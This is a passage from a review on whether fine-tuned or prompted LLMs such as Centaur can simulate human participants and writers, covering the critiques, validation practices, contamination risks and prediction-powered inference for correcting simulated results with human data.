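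The comparison with people on τ-bench gives some reason for doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate users or people, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the overall index, below most of the general-purpose models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trained models' results to a poor understanding of complicated instructions. These models are also small, and UserLM-8b was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, few of which would have involved order numbers or refund disputes.

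## Models trained to predict human choices

A user's next message could take so many forms that predictions of it are hard to score. In many psychology experiments, people repeatedly choose between a few options, such as two slot machines, so predictions can be scored exactly. Researchers have fine-tuned LLMs on millions of these choices. Accepting or ignoring a suggested word is a similar decision, but these studies have rarely included it.

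### Scoring a predicted choice

The researcher describes the experiment in words, adds everything the participant has seen and done so far, and stops the text just before the participant's next key press. The researcher then reads off the probability that the LLM gives to the key the person pressed. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all *T* choices:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(\text{choice}_t)$$

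Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same quantity as surprisal, usually with a natural logarithm instead of base 2. A lower score is better. With two options, a model that gives a probability of 0.64 to the chosen one scores −ln 0.64, or 0.45. A model that guesses at random gives each option 0.5 and scores 0.69.

Overconfidence makes a model's score worse. Suppose people choose the left slot machine 64% of the time, with no detectable pattern. A model that always gives left a probability of 0.64 averages a score of 0.65. A model that always gives it 0.9 scores 0.11 when people choose left and 2.30 when they choose right, which averages 0.90. That is worse than guessing, even though both models correctly rate left as more likely. To get down to 0.45, a model has to use the circumstances to predict who will choose what and when.

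### From two tasks to 160 experiments

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, gave descriptions of choices to LLaMA, an LLM with 65 billion parameters, and took the activations from its last layer. They then fitted a logistic regression to these activations to predict what people chose, leaving LLaMA itself unchanged. They called the resulting model CENTaUR.

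One of their datasets had over a million choices between gambles with stated odds. The other came from the horizon task, in which people first play two slot machines as instructed and then choose freely between them either one or six times. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six choices left, because people have time to use what they learn. Dividing the published totals by the 67,200 choices in this dataset gives scores, where lower is better, of 0.39 for CENTaUR, 0.43 for a specialized cognitive model and 0.69 for LLaMA without the regression, which is no better than guessing. On the gambles, CENTaUR's score was only about 3% lower than the best cognitive model's.

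These versions treated all participants alike. When Binz and Schulz adjusted both models to each participant in the horizon task, both improved, but the cognitive model improved more, which reduced CENTaUR's lead from 0.046 to 0.004 per choice.

Binz and Schulz also fitted CENTaUR to both tasks and tested it on a third, which offered one option with stated odds and another with a list of past outcomes. It scored about 0.52, compared with 0.73 for LLaMA. Like the human participants, it relied too much on the option with stated odds, even though it had not been fitted to data from that task.

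The successor, now spelled Centaur, is much broader. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 experiments into text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Besides gambles and slot machines, it covers memory, learning to sort objects into categories, and planning over several steps.

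The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Binz and colleagues fine-tuned with a method called QLoRA. This method freezes the original weights, stores them in compressed form and trains a small addition to each layer:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here *X* is the input to the layer, *W* holds the frozen weights, *α* controls the strength of the addition, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are thin matrices that training can change. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With thin matrices of width 8, as in Centaur, the addition contains 131,072. Across the whole model, the number of new weights was 0.15% of the number of old ones, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, so it did not learn to write instructions.

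Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur's negative log-likelihood per choice (lower is better) averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of established cognitive models. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the option the person chose, and 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive model in every experiment but one.

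The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Each had a single set of parameters for everybody. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such models to one person and predict that person's other choices. Centaur also has one set of weights, but it can pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the text. The shrinking lead in the horizon task suggests that this ability could matter a good deal.

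### New stories, new tasks

Predicting what new participants will choose in familiar experiments is of limited use to someone planning a new experiment, so Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
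| Slot machines, with a third machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the structure of the choices. Centaur's largest lead over a cognitive model came with three slot machines, but that model was a weak baseline. Its parameters came from the horizon task, which has two machines, and its score was not much better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing among three. Psych-101 contained some experiments with more than three machines but none with exactly three.

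Centaur's probabilities also helped to predict how long people took to respond, since people tend to be slower when several options look about equally good. Regressions using Centaur's probabilities explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'. These figures include lasting differences between participants, so they overstate how much of the hesitation before a particular choice the probabilities explain.

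In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. With enough trainable weights added, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a newer collection. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new ones. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with no training on human choices scored 0.87 on the new experiments, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat it. Training on 160 experiments therefore did not make up for the smaller models' size when the task was new. More participants of the same kind would not have helped much,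 since the gain from each doubling of the training data was shrinking.

### Does Centaur use the task?

People's choices often depend on their earlier ones. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialized cognitive models even without a description of the task. In other tests, Centaur had the task but not the earlier choices, and it did worse than the specialized models. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

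In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a rule always to output "J". Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when given only the choices. It predicted best with the original text, but Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions.

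The misleading rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text that followed it showed a participant pressing other keys instead of obeying. A good predictor of that participant should ignore the rule too. A model that sees only the choices also need not fall to chance, because people do repeat themselves. The experiment does show that a model can score well on these tasks while making little use of the instructions. That would be a serious weakness in a new experiment where the instructions are all it has to go on.

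Oh and Gobet tested which parts of the text their models use. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic wording, but kept the choices. In one of the experiments, for example, participants learn to sort shapes into two categories, and the original record gives the shape, the key pressed and the right answer. Across 27 experiments, the replacement removed 75.7% of the information that the models had learned to use and made their predictions worse than chance. The models therefore did not rely on earlier choices alone.

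However, these were smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the models had never seen text with the details blanked out. Training a separate model on the blanked-out text would show how well a model can predict from the choices alone.

Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's results when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* in May 2026. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks could not refute the wider program but were enough to "shift the burden of proof".

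### Predicting one choice or producing a whole session

Suppose someone chooses the left machine 50 times and then the right one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same program had to make the choices itself, it would choose one machine forever. It predicts well because it sees the person's real previous choice before each prediction, whereas a simulated participant has only its own previous choices.

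Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both on predicting the next choice and on playing by itself. In one task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when the two models played on their own, Centaur adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to match came from a simple learning program instead of people, so this part of the study is not a direct comparison with human behavior.

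In the horizon task, which involved human data, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur, playing alone, didn't. It also didn't improve over the session as people do. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the right one. A specialized model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices on that test and at producing human-like ones.

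This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who ran Centaur alone on the horizon task and reported human-like play. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. But Binz and colleagues counted the averages as equivalent if they were within three points of each other, about the standard deviation among people. The studies also looked at different things, and a player can earn a normal total without improving at the normal rate. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback, but their paper includes no response from the Centaur team.

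### Human limits

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues asked Centaur to do things that no person could. O'Grady (2025) describes their tests in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. With a suitable prompt, it also gave reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur behaves this way because it was built without any of the basic limits on human cognition.

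Psych-101 includes tests of digit memory, so Centaur's training data included examples of people forgetting. But people in those experiments are very unlikely to have attempted 256 digits, and training on ordinary cases evidently did not give Centaur a general limit on memory. Simulated typists such as CRTypist avoid this failure because their designers build forgetting into them.

Centaur complied with absurd requests in these tests but ignored one in Liu and Ding's, possibly because their text included a record of a person behaving normally, which the model could imitate instead. If so, Centaur is most human-like when it has human behavior to copy, which also fits its trouble playing alone.

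Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that when Centaur came out, Binz said other researchers needed to validate it and called it "probably the worst version" there would ever be. Binz was giving a general caution, not responding to the memory test.

### Prediction and explanation

Bowers argues that Centaur would explain nothing about the mind even if its choices always matched people's. Bowers compares the model and the mind to a digital clock and a mechanical one, which can show the same time but have nothing in common inside. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that grow stronger the longer they go unused. Centaur could learn to predict such behavior as easily as real human behavior, so its success doesn't show which mechanisms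 people have.

Orr and colleagues also point out that people never did the experiments in the form that Centaur receives. In a go/no-go task, for example, people see a signal and must quickly press a key or hold back, while Centaur reads a description of the signal with no time pressure. Giving people the written version would show how much of their behavior depends on the original setting.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, looked for other models that could match Centaur. They gave ordinary LLMs information about the structure of the spaceship task, without training them on people's choices. Some fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur did, and the differences were not always statistically significant. This makes a good fit weaker evidence of a human-like process, though Centaur's predictions are still as accurate as before.

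Binz and colleagues offered a partial answer in their original paper, where they used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another LLM, generated a rule from the data: choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The rule fitted people's choices better than three older theories did, but not as well as Centaur did.

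Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had chosen the product favored by a more reliable expert, even though the other product had more positive ratings. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting positive ratings and following the best expert produced a model about as accurate as Centaur. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the new model scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule.

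In this example, the researchers used Centaur to find where an explanation was missing, but the model did not explain the choices. Oh and Gobet defend a similarly modest use, in which these models estimate how predictable people are in a given task, and therefore how much a theory could improve. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

A simulation also may not need to explain the behavior it reproduces. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without modeling how proteins fold. By that standard, Centaur's lack of a theory is acceptable, and the problem is its behavior when it plays alone.

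### Rewording the question

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgments of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too similar to text the model had already seen. They greatly altered the meaning of 30 scenarios by changing a few words, or sometimes only a letter. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original did so "to shave him" in the new version.

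In the final sample, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four LLMs rated both sets, ten times each. With the rewording, people's average rating for cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and campaigning to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini gave both about 3.8.

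| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The correlations for the original wording are much less impressive than they look. The 30 actions fall into two groups, with average human ratings of about 3 for the good ones and −2.7 for the bad ones, and nothing in between. A program that gave every good action one rating and every bad action another would correlate at 0.99 with people. This figure follows from the published ratings. Many of the reworded actions fall in the middle of the scale, so a high correlation is harder to reach.

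The average change in rating is therefore the clearer result, and it was too small for all four models. Centaur and Llama did better than the two GPT models. Their ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.83 and 0.80, compared with 0.54 for people, and neither difference from people was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, a second test, of whether one regression line could describe both people and the model, found a significant difference for each. Centaur's results were close to Llama's throughout, so training on ten million choices seems to have made little difference here.

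Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one might well account for how "rightfully" changes the meaning of the sentence. But the test is useful for simulated writers, who would constantly have to judge whether a suggestion that differs by one word still says what they mean.

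### Earlier comparisons without special training

Two studies from 2024 tested LLMs that had not been trained on records of human choices. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez compared LLMs with an instance-based learning model, which stores past situations, choices and outcomes. It values an option by averaging the outcomes of similar experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. The LLMs quickly used feedback about a person's earlier choices to improve their predictions. The instance-based model better captured how people explore and their tendency to settle for a worse goal that takes fewer steps to reach. In the later results on the horizon task, LLMs were again weak on exploration, even after fine-tuning.

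In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues compared votes by GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with votes that people had cast on the same kind of ballot in an earlier experiment. The models' votes depended on the voting method and on the order of the options. Persona prompts reduced some of these biases and brought the votes closer to people's, but asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. Raising the temperature made the votes more varied but less accurate.

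Both studies used models that are now old, and later evidence suggests that chat models may be a poor starting point. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned only base models for this reason, citing a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues. That study found that instruction tuning and related training make models' choices less like people's, across model families and sizes, which agrees with the results on reading times.

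### Writers' choices

No one seems to have trained a Centaur-style model to predict whether writers accept a suggestion or which of two wordings they pick. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues list psycholinguistics among the areas they still want to add. The successors that Oh and Gobet survey include models trained on social surveys, economic decisions and social media, but none trained on records of composing text.

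The nearest examples only partly match a model trained on people's choices between given wordings. ScholaWrite's models predicted a writer's next intention or edit. WSTypist chooses whether to accept a suggestion, but it learned to do so from rewards, not from records of people's choices. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study of programming, is a closer match. It used records from 535 programmers to predict whether they would accept a piece of suggested code, so that the software could hide suggestions they were likely to reject.

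Suitable data exist for prose too. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 people writing with GPT-3 in 1,445 sessions, including which suggestions they took and which they dismissed. A researcher could write out each decision as text, with the draft so far, the suggestions offered and the writer's response, and fine-tune a model to predict the response. However, the log doesn't show what the writer had in mind. Someone who dismisses a good sentence may dislike it or may already have another one ready.

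Such a model would need to beat a tougher baseline than guessing. A program that gave every word an 18% chance that the writer would pick a suggestion, the average rate in Li and Feit's data, would score 0.47 on data with that rate without using the text or the suggestions. That is far better than the 0.69 for guessing and close to Centaur's average of 0.44. A program that also used each writer's usual rate would do better still. A model that beat both programs would then have to write with suggestions on its own and keep picking them at close to the human rate as its own earlier choices replaced the writer's.

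## Testing whether a simulated writer can replace a human one

Suppose a company has built a keyboard that suggests whole phrases and wants to know whether people accept them more often than single words. It can recruit a few hundred people or run simulated writers overnight. Most of the debate about replacing research participants with LLMs concerns surveys and short psychology experiments, but the arguments and the methods for checking a simulation also apply to writing.

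### The case for simulated participants

Simulated participants are cheap and quick. A conversation costs 10 cents with SimulatorArena's simulated users and $6.50 with people, so the company could try dozens of designs for the price of testing one on people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, add that simulations could help students and researchers in poorer countries who can't afford human studies. Researchers could also use them to explore questions that no experiment can answer, such as the effects of a major policy change. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge serious faults, including too little variety and too much eagerness to please, but consider them fixable.

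Anthis and colleagues draw some of their best evidence from a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, which compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. The correlation, adjusted for measurement error, was 91% for GPT-4's predictions and 84% for laypeople's. Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to predict how people would respond, not to play a participant, and Anthis and colleagues expect this approach to work better as developers tune models more heavily to be assistants. They also point out that Hewitt and colleagues didn't report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

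Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 experiments from psychology and management journals. It reproduced 76% of the significant main effects and 47% of the significant interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In a later version with 156 experiments and three models, the figures were 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. The lower figures would apply to whether phrase suggestions help slow typists more than fast ones, because that is an interaction. The experiments all used written scenarios. Cui and colleagues left out studies that observed behavior, a criterion that would exclude most research on typing.

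Simulations with GPT-4 also produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose half of a designer's ideas work on people, and GPT-4 gives a significant result for 76% of the ideas that work and 71.6% of those that don't. A significant result then raises the chance that an idea works only from 50% to 51.5%. A designer who predicts the direction of each effect would do better, because the 71.6% probably includes effects in both directions. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

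### Lin's six fallacies

Lin argues that the idea of replacing human participants depends on six fallacies.

| Fallacy | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Token prediction as human intelligence | Treating next-token prediction as the kind of intelligence people have |
| Average human | Assuming that an LLM responds as the average person would |
| Alignment as explanation | Concluding from similar results that people and LLMs produce them in the same way |
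| Anthropomorphism | Attributing beliefs, feelings or a mind to an LLM |
| Identity essentialization | Treating a label such as "Black woman" as if it determined how someone behaves |
| Substitution | Using LLMs as a primary source of evidence about people |

The average human fallacy probably matters most for writing. Developers train LLMs to be accurate and helpful, so a simulated writer tends to spell correctly, follow the instructions and finish the task. Many participants in Gröner and Chiou's study did the minimum, which may be one reason their simulation and human experiment led to different conclusions.

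Identity essentialization, in which a model ties a person's views too closely to their demographics, matters whenever a persona prompt describes a group instead of a person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how much demographics explain the variation in survey answers. For Americans' confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. Lin suggests replacing bare labels with fuller descriptions of a person's circumstances and interests.

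Treating a match between LLM and human behavior as an explanation of the human behavior is a problem for a psychologist who wants to know why writers pause, but less so for a designer who only needs to know which keyboard people will use more. The designer also doesn't need to care whether an LLM has beliefs or human-like intelligence, as long as its choices match people's. However, LLMs' lack of communicative intent, which Lin points out, does affect those choices. A person may reject a good phrase because they mean to say something else, but a simulated writer has no intended message unless the prompt or software supplies one.

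The substitution fallacy creates a practical dilemma because researchers need human data to show that a simulation matches people, but once they have that data they may not need the simulation. One option is to validate the simulation on a few cases and then rely on it in similar ones. Hullman and colleagues explain that this would be safe only if the model had not trained on such cases and its errors did not distort the quantity of interest. A researcher who could be sure of the second condition would have little need for the simulation.

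They also describe a way around the first condition. The keyboard company could list every design it is considering, such as each combination of suggestion length, number and position. It could then test a random sample of them on people and use the results to estimate how accurate the simulation is across the whole list. The estimate holds even if the model has memorized some of the cases, because the tested designs were chosen at random. But it only covers typical accuracy, so the simulation could still be wrong about a particular design.

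### Simulating first and testing people afterward

Many researchers on both sides accept the compromise of using simulations to decide what to test, then running the test with people. Anthis and colleagues think LLMs are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. Lin recommends them for trying out ideas before a more expensive human study, and Hullman and colleagues also limit unadjusted simulations to exploration. Li and Feit take a similar view of their simulated typist.

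*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this use on three foreign-policy experiments. GPT-4o was given a persona for each participant, and the simulated participants either decided alone or discussed the problem in a group. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in all three individual experiments and in five of the six group comparisons. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes screening ideas this way, using a model trained on responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for new studies were 26% closer to the human distributions than the base model's. Training on some conditions in a study improved predictions for the others by 71%, so testing a few designs on people could make simulations of the rest much better.

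A simulation can also help find faults in the materials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the reasoning that LLMs write out before answering, to check whether different groups would interpret a question as intended. In a writing study, this might reveal that an instruction like "make it suitable" is ambiguous. The reasoning is only a source of ideas, because it can leave out things that affected the LLM's answer.

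Simulated pilots are risky for deciding how many people to recruit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that simulated answers exaggerate effects and lead to human studies that are too small. In the first version of Cui and colleagues' study, the simulated effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals. The number of people needed is roughly proportional to 1 over the square of the effect size, so a study planned around an effect inflated by that much would recruit only about half the people it needs (1/1.43² ≈ 0.49). If it was meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it would have about a 50% chance.

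Simulations are therefore safer for ranking designs than for estimating how much better one is. Even the ranking is unreliable when the differences are small. In one set of simulated social situations that Hullman and colleagues describe, the LLM got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

### Setting up a fair test

Researchers should start a validation by writing down the conclusion that the simulation has to reproduce. For the keyboard, this might be that people accept phrases at least five percentage points more often than single words. With a vaguer goal, such as human-like typing, they can pick whichever measure came out well. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) follows this principle by rebuilding published experiments and comparing human and simulated effects one hypothesis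 at a time. Anthis and colleagues recommend publishing the simulation's predictions before collecting the human data, preferably with forecasts by human experts.

The human data should also be new to the model. An LLM that has trained on a study's results may repeat them without predicting anything, a problem called contamination. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) measured the effect by adding test questions to the training data of a small language model. Questions that appeared four times inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19 points. These were ordinary test questions rather than experimental results, but textbooks and websites may well repeat a famous experiment that often. Zhu and colleagues used human experiments published in 2022, so GPT-4o may have trained on the results.

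Contamination is hard to detect without access to the training data. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several of the articles and took its failure to give them as a sign that it had not trained on those articles. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a stricter test, in which the LLM had to state a study's published effect size and any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of it was flagged. In *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments for comparing people with AI models, open models named an experiment's source paper 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%. Recognizing the paper didn't seem to affect how well a model matched people.

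A model that can't name a source may still have learned from it, and different tests for this contamination can give very different results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated that 13.8% of a popular exam for LLMs was contaminated, based on searching the web for the questions, but 72.5% based on probing the models' behavior. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a slight variation on a known task can still count as contamination, so rewording the task may not be enough. The safest data are unpublished or more recent than the model's training. Few researchers take this precaution. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared LLMs' predictions of new data with predictions by people. Contamination is a particular risk in research on writing, which often uses Wikipedia articles, public essays or published keystroke logs.

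People and simulated writers should get the same instructions and materials. Cui and colleagues had to adapt about 35% of their experiments for GPT-4, for example by describing pictures in words. Main effects replicated 69% of the time in the adapted experiments and 80% in the others, though the adapted ones may have been harder to simulate anyway. A good check is to give the adapted materials to people too. *CogGym* did this for 15 experiments with 521 new people, whose average responses matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. People came much closer with the same materials, so the adaptation can't explain most of the model's shortfall.

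### Comparing the results

Researchers should compare the spread of simulated and human responses as well as their averages. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player who asks for one point less than the opponent receives 20 more. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Too little variation can also make an effect look bigger, because researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. If simulated writers vary half as much as people, the same difference looks twice as large.

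Differences between groups need a separate check. In the survey comparison by Chen and colleagues, simulated groups differed from one another two to four times as much as real ones. A company using the simulation to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases.

The prompt and the model should vary too, because LLMs are sensitive to wording in ways that people aren't. Lin notes that adding "let's think step by step" to a reasoning problem improves LLMs' answers but not people's. LLMs can also miss changes that matter. When Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved only about a fifth as far as people's.

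Nobody seems to have measured how much a simulated writer's acceptance of suggestions depends on the phrasing of the prompt. If equally sensible phrasings give acceptance rates with a standard deviation of four percentage points, a simulation that uses one phrasing has a standard error of at least four points, however many sessions it runs. Averaging over ten phrasings would reduce this part of the error to 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. The choice of model can matter as much. In τ-bench, changing the model that simulated the customer moved one agent's success rate by almost nine points.

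Comparing an LLM with a simple baseline shows whether the LLM adds anything. Chen and colleagues used a table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the four LLMs they tested at best matched the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the LLMs were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, and using larger models did not solve the problem. For the keyboard, a suitable baseline would be each writer's usual acceptance rate.

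*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a more informative comparison, the number of human examples an ordinary prediction program needs to match the LLM. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) report that GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated with the real answers at 0.443. An ordinary program reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000, so it would need somewhat fewer than 1,000 examples to match the LLM.

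Finally, researchers should publish their failures, including unusable outputs and prompts they tried and dropped. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report what their simulations predicted alongside what people later did, which would show how much to trust the next prediction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) treats the outcome of such a check as a choice between trusting the simulation, correcting it and abandoning it.

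### Correcting a simulation with human data

A biased simulation can still be useful if a small human sample shows how biased it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Suppose simulated writers accept 30% of suggestions over 10,000 writing tasks. The company draws another 200 tasks at random from the same source and gives them to both people and simulated writers. In these matched sessions, people accept 20% of suggestions and simulated writers accept 28%. The simulation is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 8 = 22%. In general,

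$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + \left(\bar{Y}_n - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

Here $\bar{f}_N$ is the average simulated result over the *N* tasks that only the simulated writers did, and $\bar{Y}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the average human and simulated results over the *n* matched tasks.

The estimate of 22% is higher than the 20% that people accepted because simulated writers accepted fewer suggestions in the matched sessions than in the large set. This difference suggests that the 200 tasks happened to have less appealing suggestions than usual, so people would probably have accepted slightly more than 20% over all the tasks. This reasoning fails if the large set contains a different kind of task, for example because an LLM invented the tasks.

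The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty in the large simulated average and in the correction:

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N}}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between the human and simulated results, and $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}$ is the variance of the simulated results. Suppose acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across sessions for both people and simulated writers, and the differences have a standard deviation of 18 points. The interval is then 22% ± 2.5 points. The human sessions alone would give 20% ± 2.8 points. To get the narrower interval from people alone, the company would need about 241 sessions instead of 200. These calculations assume that the sessions are independent, so they would need to be adjusted if 20 people did ten sessions each.

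The method can make the estimate worse. If the human and simulated results were unrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 28 points and the interval would widen to ±3.9. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the simulation gets:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

A weight of λ = 0 ignores the simulation and gives 20%, while λ = 1 gives the earlier 22%. With the standard deviations of 20, 20 and 18, the best weight is about 0.58, which gives 21.2% ± 2.2 points. This is as precise as an estimate from 306 human sessions.

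Other methods use the matched sessions to identify when the simulation is inaccurate. For example, if simulated writers accept too many long phrases but the right number of short ones, the researcher can correct the results for long phrases and leave the rest unchanged.

All these corrections apply to a specific quantity, such as an average. They don't make any individual simulated session more realistic.

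### When the correction saves human data

The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between sessions. If it explains a share *R*² of the variation in human results, and the simulated set is large, *n* human sessions are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - R^2}$$

An *R*² of 0.10 is worth 11% more people, and an *R*² of 0.40 is worth 67% more.

Wei and Zhu measured the gain in effective sample size for 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on health and one on opinions. They used demographic records for more than three million people from another survey to predict the answers of people outside the two surveys. The table shows the average gain when estimating an average answer.

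| Source of the predictions | Health survey | Opinion survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Ordinary program trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best LLM | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so the best LLM added the equivalent of about 99 people. Wei and Zhu see a role for LLMs mainly when a question is new and has no earlier answers to train on. Hullman and colleagues cite a somewhat larger gain in a study of moral dilemmas, where adding 100,000 LLM predictions to 10,000 human decisions was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, or about 13%. These gains are far smaller than those in the keyboard example, which assumed a correlation of about 0.6 between human and simulated results.

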